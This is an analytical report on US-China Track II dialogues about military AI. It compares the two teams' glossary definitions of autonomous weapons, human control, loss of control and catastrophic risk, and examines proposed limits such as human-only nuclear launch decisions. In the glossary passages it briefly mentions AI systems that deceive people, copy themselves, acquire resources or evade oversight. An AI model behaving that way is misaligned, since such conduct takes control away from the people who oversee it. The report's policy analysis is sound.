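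But the American participants' access depends on who won the last election. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman served in the Obama White House. Since January 2025 their political opponents have run the executive branch. Former Secretary of State John Kerry gave opening remarks at a New York event about the dialogue, according to CISS, but he is out of office too. Xi has been in power since the series began, so the Chinese team has always had the same leader to advise. The asymmetry argument therefore seems stronger to me on audiences than on scripts, at least while Republicans hold the White House.

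Edelman told Brookings that an unofficial (Track II) dialogue can never claim more access than an official (Track I) one, and that it has to justify itself with better ideas. On the Chinese side, access also depends on permission. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, argued in October 2026 that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

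American institutions have mostly not treated the asymmetry as a reason to stop the talks. *The Study of U.S. Think Tanks' Cognition of Sino-US Track II Diplomacy* (Li and Guo, 2025) reviews 18 reports by 13 leading US think tanks and finds them largely positive about such talks. This is not surprising, since think tanks run many of these dialogues. *China and Deep Bench Diplomatic Power*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, is a more telling case. It contrasts China's party discipline and central strategy with America's scattered diplomacy, and recommends that the United States expand its Track II networks.

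### What could leak

A frank conversation about AI can give a rival useful information. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) worry about two kinds of leak from talks on advanced AI. The first is "proliferation," the spread of know-how that helps someone build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure," information that reveals, against a government's wishes, how capable its systems already are.

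Conversations about safety can spread know-how that has other uses. In one common safety technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to misbehave but also more useful to its owner, so a delegate who explains how to do it well also helps owners who want to use their models for hacking.

Disclosure is harder to prevent, because listeners can infer much from what a speaker emphasises. If the American experts keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the Chinese experts may conclude, correctly or not, that American models have become better at biology. A company that mentions a new test for a dangerous ability gives a similar hint. Delegates may also reveal secrets on purpose to build trust.

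A rival that learns that the AI in a country's critical infrastructure is easy to fool knows what to attack, and a rival that becomes more certain about the other side's military strength may act more boldly. But governments sometimes reveal their capabilities to reassure each other, and it's unclear whether more openness would speed up an AI race or slow it down. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which openness makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

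They consider a topic safe if people can discuss it usefully without non-public information about technical details or anyone's capabilities. By this test, delegates can compare national regulations, propose international institutions, discuss red lines and debate published research on AI accidents. They can also discuss norms for publishing research, because knowing the norms doesn't help anyone get around them. Details of how a company protects its models from theft would fail the test, because a thief could use them.

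For technical work, Guest and Williams look for research that makes AI safer without making it much more capable. Examples include anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour by an AI system, and research on how AI systems with different owners interact, a problem that neither country can solve alone. They also suggest that experts could share methods for checking whether a model can evade human oversight, but should be more careful with methods for checking whether it can help make a weapon. Testers often have to coax a dangerous ability out of a model to measure it, and an attacker could use the same techniques. Even tests of evasion carry some risk, since a good test of whether an AI agent can copy itself might help someone build a better agent.

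Much of the Brookings–Tsinghua work would pass. The glossaries draw heavily on published documents. The memos on how AI fails would pass if they relied on public research, but not if they described faults in a system that an army had fielded. It is less clear whether the war games would pass. Schneider valued them partly because each side's choice of scenarios showed what it feared most, but Guest and Williams worry about that kind of inference.

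Their analysis covers only leaks through the agenda and omits other important risks, such as the chance that attending a meeting could make a delegate an easier target for spies. It also doesn't address how much leakage a given gain in safety would justify. And it concerns advanced AI in general, while in military talks much more of the relevant detail is secret.

The balance has also changed since 2024. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. The narrower gap leaves American delegates with less of a lead to give away and Chinese delegates with more to reveal. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued for the renewed official talks because they could teach Washington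 about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can make the same argument about learning from the United States. Chan's answer is "selective sharing", in which both sides start with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time.

### Who is missing

Track II dialogues exclude serving officers almost by definition. Sun suggests in CISS's 2026 report that retired officers can discuss risk assessment, ethics and decisions in a crisis while official talks on military AI remain difficult. Retired officers can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Jack Shanahan, who takes part in the Thailand series, left the Pentagon in 2020, before language models became a serious military subject. The official observers invited to some Brookings–Tsinghua meetings may fill part of this gap, but they came to listen.

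Engineers are scarce too. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024), Sun and Xu, who was at an American technology think tank, wrote that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They argued that this narrowed the talks to geopolitics at the expense of technical problems, and that scientists could work together on safety tests and would be less likely to politicise every question. Sun belongs to the Chinese team, so this is partly a criticism of his own dialogue. None of the 17 people on its 2024 list gave a weapons programme or an AI company as an employer, though the professor with the human–computer laboratory came closest.

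The lack of weapons engineers matters most when the talks turn to testing. A former general can say an AI-guided missile needs thorough tests, but someone who has run such tests is better placed to say which ones would catch a failure and whether a navy could afford them. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, includes Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues with industry and technical experts among the options for working with China in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

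Companies have had a small part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, through Meserole and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, who spoke at the Bali round. Other dialogues have included more companies. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held digital economy talks with the China-U.S. Green Fund that included industry experts and covered semiconductors as well as AI. The names of both delegations were published.

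Adding engineers and company staff would make the discussions more concrete, but it would also increase the risks that Guest and Williams describe. Someone who tests an unreleased model could accidentally reveal its abilities, which a professor who has read only published papers can't do. An engineer working on a classified weapon could be prosecuted for answering the wrong question. Companies and ministries would probably let such people attend only with tight instructions, so the Americans would also be keeping to a script.

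## Why are there two glossaries, and where do the definitions differ?

The most detailed texts from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are two glossaries. The American team wrote one and the Chinese team wrote the other, each drawing mainly on its own country's official documents and scholarship. The glossaries cover largely the same terms, but many of the definitions differ, so a weapon can fit a term in one glossary but not in the other.

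No common glossary exists, although people who describe the project often speak of one. Forrest told the January 2025 webinar that the presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary", but neither team's 2024 glossary has an entry on the control of nuclear weapons. China Daily reported that Kahl had described a "shared glossary". According to the Brookings transcript, he said only that the teams had worked together on "a glossary".

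In September 2023, CISS announced that the terminology group would settle the principles of a "joint glossary" and then release it. But in April 2024, Hass and Kahl explained for Brookings that the teams "did not reach for the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". In CISS's interim report from the same month, the Chinese team still wrote of a "joint interpretation" of 25 terms. It had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42. The two lists had also shared 25 terms in September 2023, so the phrase may mean only that both teams were working on those terms.

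A negotiated definition would have been hard to use. An American officer has to follow the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a Chinese diplomat has to follow Beijing's, whatever a group of scholars agrees on in Munich. Wording that suited both governments would have to skip the points on which they differ, such as whether a weapon is still autonomous when someone can call it back, and readers would see an agreement that didn't exist.

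### Three rounds of publication

| Date | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | First six terms discussed in Munich | The same six terms |
| 30 August 2024 | First version | Interim findings, with 26 entries |
| March 2025 | Nine terms added | *Risks (Part I)* |
| 20 January 2026 | One term added | *Risks (Part II)*, on loss of control |

In Munich the teams compared their definitions of weapons system, autonomous weapons system, unmanned system and lethality. They also compared their views on how autonomy differs from automation and how people and machines interact. The American glossary is a single web page that Brookings (2024) has updated twice. The Chinese team published three separate reports, the first of which was CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

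Brookings doesn't mark which entry it added in January 2026. It is more likely to be "loss of control" than "dual-use technology", the last entry on the page, because CISS posted its own definition of "loss of control" on the same day.

The 2025 and 2026 additions are mostly about risk. Dong told the webinar that by 2023 everyone agreed on the need to manage AI risks but not on what those risks were. Many of the dangers people named were old cybersecurity problems that AI made worse, and she wanted to know which were new.

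Fourteen people signed the Chinese findings of August 2024. They include two professors at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology who were not on CISS's list of team members that April. One of them, Zhu Qichao, directs the university's institute for defence technology and strategy. The American team stressed that none of its definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them.

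In August 2024 both glossaries had the same five sections, running from weapons to the relationship between people and machines, which makes some of the mismatches easy to spot. The Americans defined a swarm as a network of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their own actions under some human direction. Under the same heading, the first Chinese definition describes a cluster of AI servers, and the second describes simple individuals that cooperate to solve a complex task. Neither mentions drones. The Chinese word in the heading, *jiqun*, can mean a swarm or a cluster, and the server definition comes from a national computing standard.

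### What makes a weapon autonomous

The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself, even if a supervisor can override it.

This definition depends only on what the machine can do. The directive separately requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and fielding, as Qi Haotian of Peking University explains in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons as a class.

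The Chinese entry comes from a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper contains no one-sentence definition. In it, China argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern in a drone that only gathers intelligence, and that a weapon with autonomy at some steps of an attack is not necessarily indiscriminate. It concludes that a general ban could damage countries' legitimate defences. China proposes instead to divide autonomous weapons into an "unacceptable" class, which states would prohibit, and an "acceptable" class, which they would regulate.

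Unacceptable weapons have five features:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody has a way to stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon carries out its lethal task whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people predicted.

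On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited. The Chinese text adds that the features are "not limited to" these, which leaves room for a sixth, but a sixth requirement would narrow the prohibited class.

The English word "irreversibility" is a misleading name for the third test, since every killing is irreversible. The Chinese original by Xiao and colleagues uses a term that means "impossible to terminate". The translation is also looser in describing acceptable weapons, which must always remain under human control. The English requires that they allow "human intervention at any time", while the Chinese requires that a person be able to halt them at any time. A weapon that an operator could redirect but not stop would meet only the English definition.

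### One munition under both definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an army builds one that compares its camera images with stored images of air-defence radars, picks a radar and dives at it, while an operator watches and can recall it. Military writers would say it has a human on the loop.

Under the American definition this munition is autonomous, because it selects and attacks its target without needing the operator to do anything. It falls outside China's unacceptable class because the operator can stop it. It also attacks only radars and, if its software is fixed before launch, doesn't learn after launch. Changing the design moves it between the Chinese classes but rarely affects whether it is autonomous under the American definition.

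| Design of the munition | Autonomous in the US sense? | "Unacceptable" to China? | "Acceptable" to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each target | No | No | Yes |
| Picks its own radar; operator can recall it | Yes | No | Yes, if recall always works |
| Picks its own radar; no recall | Yes | No, since it attacks only radars and does not learn | No, since nobody can halt it |
| Attacks anyone; no recall; learns in flight | Yes | Yes | No |

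The munition without a recall link fits neither Chinese class. If a state built one to keep radio silence, its neighbours could not tell from the working paper's two categories whether China wanted to prohibit or regulate it. The classification in the second row is also less certain than it looks. If the enemy jams the radio link for ten minutes, nobody can halt the munition during that time, so whether it is acceptable could depend on the enemy's equipment.

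The American glossary also makes loitering munitions hard to classify, but for a different reason. One of its definitions excludes missiles from "unmanned systems", while the Pentagon's own dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle, a contradiction the American team pointed out in a footnote. A loitering munition is part drone and part missile, so even two American officials could disagree about what to call it.

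### What it would mean to "ban autonomous weapons"

An American official who follows the Pentagon's definition would read a treaty to "ban autonomous weapons" as banning every design in the table except the first, along with a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises. A Chinese official who follows the working paper could read the same treaty as banning only the last design. If both countries signed and China then fielded the munition with a recall link, the United States would consider it a violation and China would not.

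Changing the label to "unacceptable autonomous weapons" would clear up the misunderstanding but leave little of the ban. A weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop or predict, since it might attack their own troops.

The two policies therefore differ less in practice than their wording suggests. The United States defines a broad category but prohibits nothing in it outright, while China would prohibit a whole category that contains few weapons anyone is likely to build. Neither policy would stop an army from fielding the recallable munition.

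Negotiators could avoid the label and describe the feature that worries them. A promise not to field any weapon that operators cannot stop after launch would be too broad, because it would also ban artillery shells. A promise not to field weapons that choose their own targets and that operators cannot stop after launch would cover the third and fourth designs. Both governments could understand this promise in the same way. Both might still refuse it, but their disagreement would not come from different definitions.

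### Intelligent weapons

Chinese experts often speak of "intelligent" weapons, which they define as weapons whose AI, sensors and automation give them some ability to make decisions and to recognise, track and attack targets. The Chinese team compiled this definition from two decades of Chinese scholarship and added the principle that people should keep the ability to intervene when such weapons become highly autonomous.

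The Americans had no equivalent term in their doctrine. They put the US standards agency's 2008 definition of intelligence in unmanned systems under the same heading. That definition measures a machine by the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people. It describes a property that machines can have to different degrees, while the Chinese entry describes a kind of weapon.

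The difference matters when counting arsenals. A missile that a pilot aims and launches, and that uses AI to track its target, could be an intelligent weapon in the Chinese sense without being autonomous in the American one. According to Qi, Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentisation" of the armed forces. The word also covers AI for logistics, intelligence or command, so an American who takes it to mean autonomous weapons would be reading too much into it.

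### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but neither team could take a definition of it from official doctrine. The Americans used one from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that their control is effective.

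CISS notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' concept and "not an official military term". The Chinese team understands it to mean that people confirm an attack at critical points, such as when verifying the target, when locking on and before the strike, and do not rely entirely on a machine's judgement. In the Chinese original, the person gives the "final" confirmation, but the English version omits "final". The original also translates "meaningful" with a word that means "purposeful", so a Chinese reader may not see that the phrase refers to the quality of the control.

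The Chinese definition of meaningful human control is stricter. A commander who knows the area, understands the recallable munition and has good reason to expect only enemy radars there could satisfy the American definition by making an informed decision to launch. The Chinese definition would also require someone to confirm the radar before the munition dived. The munition could therefore fall outside the class of weapons that China wants to ban and still lack meaningful human control as the Chinese team defines it.

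The Chinese glossary isn't fully consistent on this. In its section on the "chain of decision", the AI system identifies the target and confirms that it is lawful, while people authorise the system to act within a defined scope under their supervision. That description fits a munition sent out with permission to attack radars, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must verify each target.

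The two governments also prefer different terms. The Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is flexible because a mine and a missile may call for different levels. Chinese officials prefer to say that AI must be controllable, and the Chinese team defines controllability, "also known as human control", as people's ability to direct, supervise, suspend or end what a system does, from research through to use. A recall button would make a weapon more controllable, but it wouldn't require anyone to approve a strike beforehand. A joint promise to keep AI weapons "under human control" would therefore leave open whether a person must approve each attack or only be able to stop it.

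### Loss of control

In the American glossary, loss of control means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misaligned goals and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing, wrote the Chinese definition of loss of control in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he started from the ordinary meaning of control and treated anything short of it as loss of control. In his definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

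The word "or" makes Li's definition much wider than the American one. Suppose a targeting program mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and an officer notices and switches it off. The incident meets the first half of Li's definition because the program did not do what its makers intended, but it does not meet the American definition because the officer was in control throughout. Americans would probably call it an error or a malfunction. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of every loss of control, China could report many ordinary faults that the United States would not.

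Drawing on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Li also includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to terrorists through AI. An American expert would usually call this misuse, because the AI does what its user asks. The two teams' definitions are closest on the most extreme case. The Chinese framework describes an AI system that suddenly becomes more capable, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, and the American definition also mentions self-replication.

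To define how much control is enough, Li borrows two legal tests of whether a state controls an armed group, and suggests replacing the group with "the AI system". A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act.

The two tests give different results for the loitering munition. The army that built it, chose the area and planned the mission has overall control, but it lacks effective control because it did not order the attack on that particular radar. Li proposes that anything short of control is loss of control. Under the effective control test, that would make every attack on a target the munition chose a loss of control, even when the attack went exactly as planned. The overall control test avoids this result but would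 allow an army to claim control over a strike it could not have stopped. Lawyers designed both tests to decide who is responsible for an act afterwards, not to keep a machine within limits while it operates.

Translation adds to the difficulty. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry, Jiang Bin, criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies. The Chinese headline on his remarks used the word that CISS translates as "loss of control", but the English version used "technological runaway". Jiang was replying to a question about American military operations, so he was blaming a government's choices rather than a system that had escaped its operators.

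### Escalation, stability and a missing word

The American team defined escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is intentional if the state meant to cross the threshold, and unintentional if it did not mean to cross it or did not expect its action to do so.

The Americans adapted this wording from a 2024 RAND study and broadened it. It covers both accidental and inadvertent escalation, although the two need different remedies. Better testing can prevent a malfunction, but to avoid unknowingly crossing a rival's lines, a state needs the rival to explain where they are. The definition also lets the other side set the threshold, so a state can escalate a conflict through an act it considers minor. The American glossary also applies these ideas in its entry on an "out of control AI-powered military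 crisis".

The American glossary defines strategic stability as "an impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition covers both conventional and nuclear force. It excludes arms races, so two countries could race to build AI weapons and still be stable if neither had a rational incentive to attack first.

Chinese scholars use "strategic stability" in several ways. A Chinese specialist in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes a school that stays close to the original nuclear theory and asks how missile defence and cyber capabilities affect it. Others extend the idea to fields such as outer space. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in an article on American military AI, divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which weakens when a state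 is tempted to strike first, and arms-race stability, which weakens when states are driven to build more weapons. They count an AI arms race as a threat to strategic stability even if no state is tempted to strike first.

Neither 2024 glossary defines "deterrence", although strategists in both countries use the word often. Jiang told The Star (*As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach*, 2024) that for China's military research institutes, the term covers both stopping a rival from doing something and forcing it to do something. American strategists usually call the forcing "compellence" and treat it as more aggressive. If a Chinese officer said a drone swarm near a disputed island was there for deterrence, an American might take that as a promise to leave things as they were, but the officer could also mean that the swarm was there to make the other side withdraw.

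### Twenty per cent of a population

The American team defines catastrophic risk with unusual precision, as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. Its definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world.

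The population threshold is 68 million people in the United States, which has a population of about 340 million; 280 million in China, which has about 1.4 billion; and under 80,000 in Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000. The existential threshold is about 1.7 billion people, whereas in philosophy an existential catastrophe usually means extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

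These numbers exclude disasters that almost anyone would call catastrophic. COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, roughly a third of one per cent of the population. An AI-designed pathogen that killed ten million Americans would also fall far below the threshold, unless it shut down half the country's infrastructure. But the infrastructure test has no minimum duration, so on a literal reading, a cyberattack that disabled half of a country's infrastructure for an afternoon would be catastrophic even if nobody died.

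The American team cites *How Much Is Enough?* for its figures. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who wrote the book, worked on nuclear planning in Robert McNamara's Pentagon in the 1960s. McNamara's planners estimated that the threat to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would deter a rational Soviet leadership from attacking. They did not mean the figures to show where a catastrophe begins. The figures give the dialogue a number to discuss, but a government that waited for a risk this large before calling its rival would wait far too long.

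### What a glossary can settle

A glossary is most useful just before an agreement. An American who hears a Chinese colleague support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons can look up the five tests for such weapons and see how little the ban would cover. Both teams also favour transparent AI, but the Chinese definition adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A promise of transparency from Beijing would therefore come with an exception broad enough to cover most military systems, which is useful to know before asking to see test results.

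Neither of the 2024 glossaries has an entry for safety or security. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns attackers. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the usual Chinese translation of the name did not have to change. CISS's English reports refer to "AI security governance", while the government framework that Li cites is called the AI *Safety* Governance Framework in English. Two delegations could therefore agree to hold a meeting on AI *anquan* and bring different experts.

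A rival can't see from outside whether a munition has a recall link or whether its software learns in flight, so two weapons that look the same could fall into different Chinese classes. Even with better definitions, governments would need inspections or shared test data to check what the other side has built.

Dong argued in September 2025 that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their interests, so defining the risk has become a contest. She sees this contest more as a necessary way to learn about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle to governing it. The fourteenth round gives her view some support, since according to CISS the teams spent part of the meeting clarifying terminology again, only three weeks after CISS had posted Li's definition of loss of control.

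## Which military uses of AI have the experts proposed to rule out?

The only military use of AI that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams clearly agree on ruling out is letting it make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They have discussed many other limits since 2019, such as targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack, but these remain open questions or the proposals of individual members. For any such limit to work in practice, the two governments have to mean the same thing by it, someone has to notice if a state breaks it, and each military has to accept what it would lose.

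### What the 2020 essays asked and what they affirmed

The leaders of the two teams, Fu and Allen, published the first list of possible limits in December 2020. Each wrote an essay about the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Allen put most of the limits as questions. He asked whether AI-enabled weapons need special restrictions on the targets they attack, whether there should be "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them, which data developers should not use to train them, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Corrupted data could make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones or the reverse.

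Neither author answered these questions. The table applies the three practical problems to each idea, with illustrative examples because the essays give none.

| Possible limit | Can the two sides define it? | Would anyone notice a breach? | What would a military lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-limits targets | Yes, if they list them, for example dams and hospitals | They would see the damage but not whether AI chose the target | Little, since the law of war already protects many such targets |
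| AI-free zones | The boundary is easy, but "AI-enabled" could cover almost any new ship or aircraft | Rarely, because nobody can see software from outside | A lot, if the zone included the Taiwan Strait |
| Off-limits training data | Only by naming kinds of data, for example civilians' medical records | Almost never, because training happens on private computers | Some accuracy |
| No corrupting of training data | Fairly well | Perhaps, but the culprit could stay hidden | A way to hide its forces from enemy software |

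A ban on corrupting data would restrict armies more than it seems to. An army could gain a lot by corrupting data so that enemy drones mistake its tanks for buses, which would work like camouflage. It would gain little from making buses look like tanks, especially if its own civilians ride them. Governments would probably find it easier to ban only data corruption that endangers civilians.

Fu instead wanted minimum standards for data. Militaries would have to collect training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately and check whether another country had contaminated it. A competent military would want to do most of this anyway, because bad data makes weapons unreliable. Militaries would therefore give up less by adopting her standards than by accepting a list of forbidden data, but the standards would also rule out less.

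According to Allen, both teams affirmed three things:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should follow international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction means telling military targets from civilian ones, and proportionality means not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Developers and operators should both be trained in the law and answer for breaking it.
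- These weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- The two countries should keep talking about the risks.

The two governments had already accepted these principles. In 2019, China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed on non-binding guidelines for lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to Lau's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* in the South China Morning Post. Under those guidelines, humans remain responsible for the weapons, development should comply with humanitarian law, and states should test the weapons fully before deployment. The teams extended the principles to the larger class of AI-enabled weapons. But the phrase "oversight or control" allows both the American preference for human judgment and the Chinese preference for controllability, so each government could sign it without changing anything.

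In her essay, Fu called for one prohibition that Allen did not list, on decision-support systems "that are not cognizant of responsibility or risk". No existing software understands responsibility as an officer does, so read literally, this would ban every program that advises a commander. Both militaries are exploring such programs, so she probably meant something narrower, perhaps software that recommends an attack without estimating the harm to civilians.

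She opposed a blanket ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves because countries would take too long to agree on one. She thought it would be more practical to hold AI weapons to existing law. Chinese scholars still make this argument. One, quoted by Fudan University, called for tiered and verifiable safeguards in place of "an abstract call for a total ban".

### Five levels of autonomy

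The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu gave an example with five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She hoped that clearer levels would make it easier to identify and preserve the human's role.

She didn't define the levels, but the last four names match the upper levels of the scale that carmakers use for self-driving vehicles. On that scale, a partially automated car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. A conditionally automated car drives itself in some conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. By analogy, a conditionally automated drone would find and attack targets alone but refer doubtful cases to its operator. If the driver doesn't respond, a car can slow down and stop. A weapon would need a rule for when its operator doesn't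 respond, such as breaking off the attack.

The scale would be difficult to apply because a weapon's autonomy is often a setting that its crew can change. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* mentions that crews can set the Patriot missile-defence system to intercept incoming missiles automatically. The same launcher could therefore be at different levels on the same day, so a single inspection would reveal little. A scale also does not prohibit anything until governments decide which levels are unacceptable.

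Under China's 2022 working paper, full autonomy alone does not make a weapon "unacceptable", so China's proposed ban might not cover a weapon at the top of Fu's scale.

### The nuclear decision and the steps before it

Hass and Kahl reported for Brookings in April 2024 that the teams had "built a common understanding" that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle that November.

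This limit is easy to define because it covers only the decision to launch. Before a president makes that decision, satellites and radars have to detect a possible attack, analysts have to judge whether it is real, and staff have to prepare options. AI could do all of this without breaking the rule. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the presidents' declaration likewise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the integration of AI into NC3, the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send nuclear orders.

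The steps before the final decision can shape it. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of response options. Suppose a program tells a president that missiles are almost certainly on their way and offers three options, all nuclear strikes. If the president picks one, a human has made the final decision, but the program has left out the option of waiting for a second radar to confirm the attack.

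One response would be to keep AI out of nuclear command and control entirely. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that countries broadly agreed on this, according to Yang's *Machine warfare is coming*. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that the United States and China would discuss it.

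Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, disagrees with Geiss about nuclear command. He calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and says that both countries should also consider the benefits. He doesn't name any, but one might be software that recognises a false alarm faster than a tired analyst. He would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, assess the risk at each one, and then look for red lines that both sides can accept. Qi Haotian gives a reason for this approach in CISS's June 2026 report, writing that AI is not simply "controlling the button" because militaries embed it at many points in large systems of people and machines.

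A ban on AI in NC3 would also be nearly impossible to check. When SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, it had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because the official sources were not clear enough. The rule about the final decision has the same weakness, because a foreign government can't see who or what decides in another country's command bunker and would probably learn of a breach only after a launch, if at all.

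Sun proposes that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the agreed principle, and possibly take it to the United Nations. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* reported in 2024 that the United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment together publicly, so of the three countries Sun names, only Russia would be making a new one. His list leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons.

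Sun would also extend the principle to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He does not define these systems, but suggests that discussion of the definition could begin in Track II dialogues. Whether both militaries would accept the rule depends almost entirely on which systems the experts include. They could easily accept it for long-range conventional missiles, which commanders normally plan to fire on human orders. They would probably refuse it for missile defence, because a person might have to approve each interception in the few minutes or seconds available.

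Sun's earlier proposal is harder to reconcile with the nuclear understanding. In the joint paper that Brookings published in November 2025, he wrote that nuclear command and control, and target identification in lethal operations, must keep a human in the loop or on the loop, while some intelligence and logistics systems could eventually do without one. Taken literally, accepting a human on the loop would allow a nuclear system that proceeds unless its supervisor objects, which the teams' understanding rules out. He may have meant only supporting functions such as warning, but a treaty would have to specify that limit.

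In the same paper he called for agreement on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, which he compared to taboos. Xiao also asked for "red lines", but meant sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate. An American who hears a Chinese colleague propose discussing red lines would have to ask whether the colleague wants to ban something or avoid talking about it.

### Kahl's pledges

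Kahl, writing in his own name, made the most specific proposals in the joint paper. Most of them concern notice and the exchange of information, but three are promises not to do something. The United States and China would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3, not to use AI to fake or manipulate official communications between them, and not to let any weapon fire in peacetime encounters between their forces unless a person had authorised it.

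**Interference with NC3.** A pledge not to use AI to interfere with NC3 is meant to prevent a government from losing touch with its nuclear forces in a crisis and concluding that an attack has begun. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, list AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons among the nuclear risks of AI, along with AI inside NC3. The pledge's boundaries are hard to draw, however. If hackers use an AI model to write malicious code and then plant it themselves, it is unclear whether AI has interfered. The pledge would also leave a state free to attack an NC3 radar with an ordinary missile. A promise not to interfere with NC3 by any means would be clearer, but it would require both militaries to give up more.

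Even the narrower wording could greatly restrict conventional warfare. Sun notes that nuclear and conventional missions often share satellite channels, missiles and bombers. A military would normally try to jam an enemy's satellites to disrupt its conventional operations. If those satellites also carried nuclear orders, using any AI in the jamming equipment would breach the pledge. As AI spreads through electronic warfare and hacking tools, the pledge would come to cover most such attacks.

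The victim would notice if its communications failed, but might not know whether AI was involved. Kahl himself describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software that could be used for hacking sits in civilian as well as military networks, and it is extremely difficult to tell from outside which military drones or satellites contain AI. Malicious code planted in advance for use in a war would be harder still to find. The pledge would not cover AI that helps a military find the other side's missile launchers either. Qi worries about this use because a state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may be tempted to fire them early.

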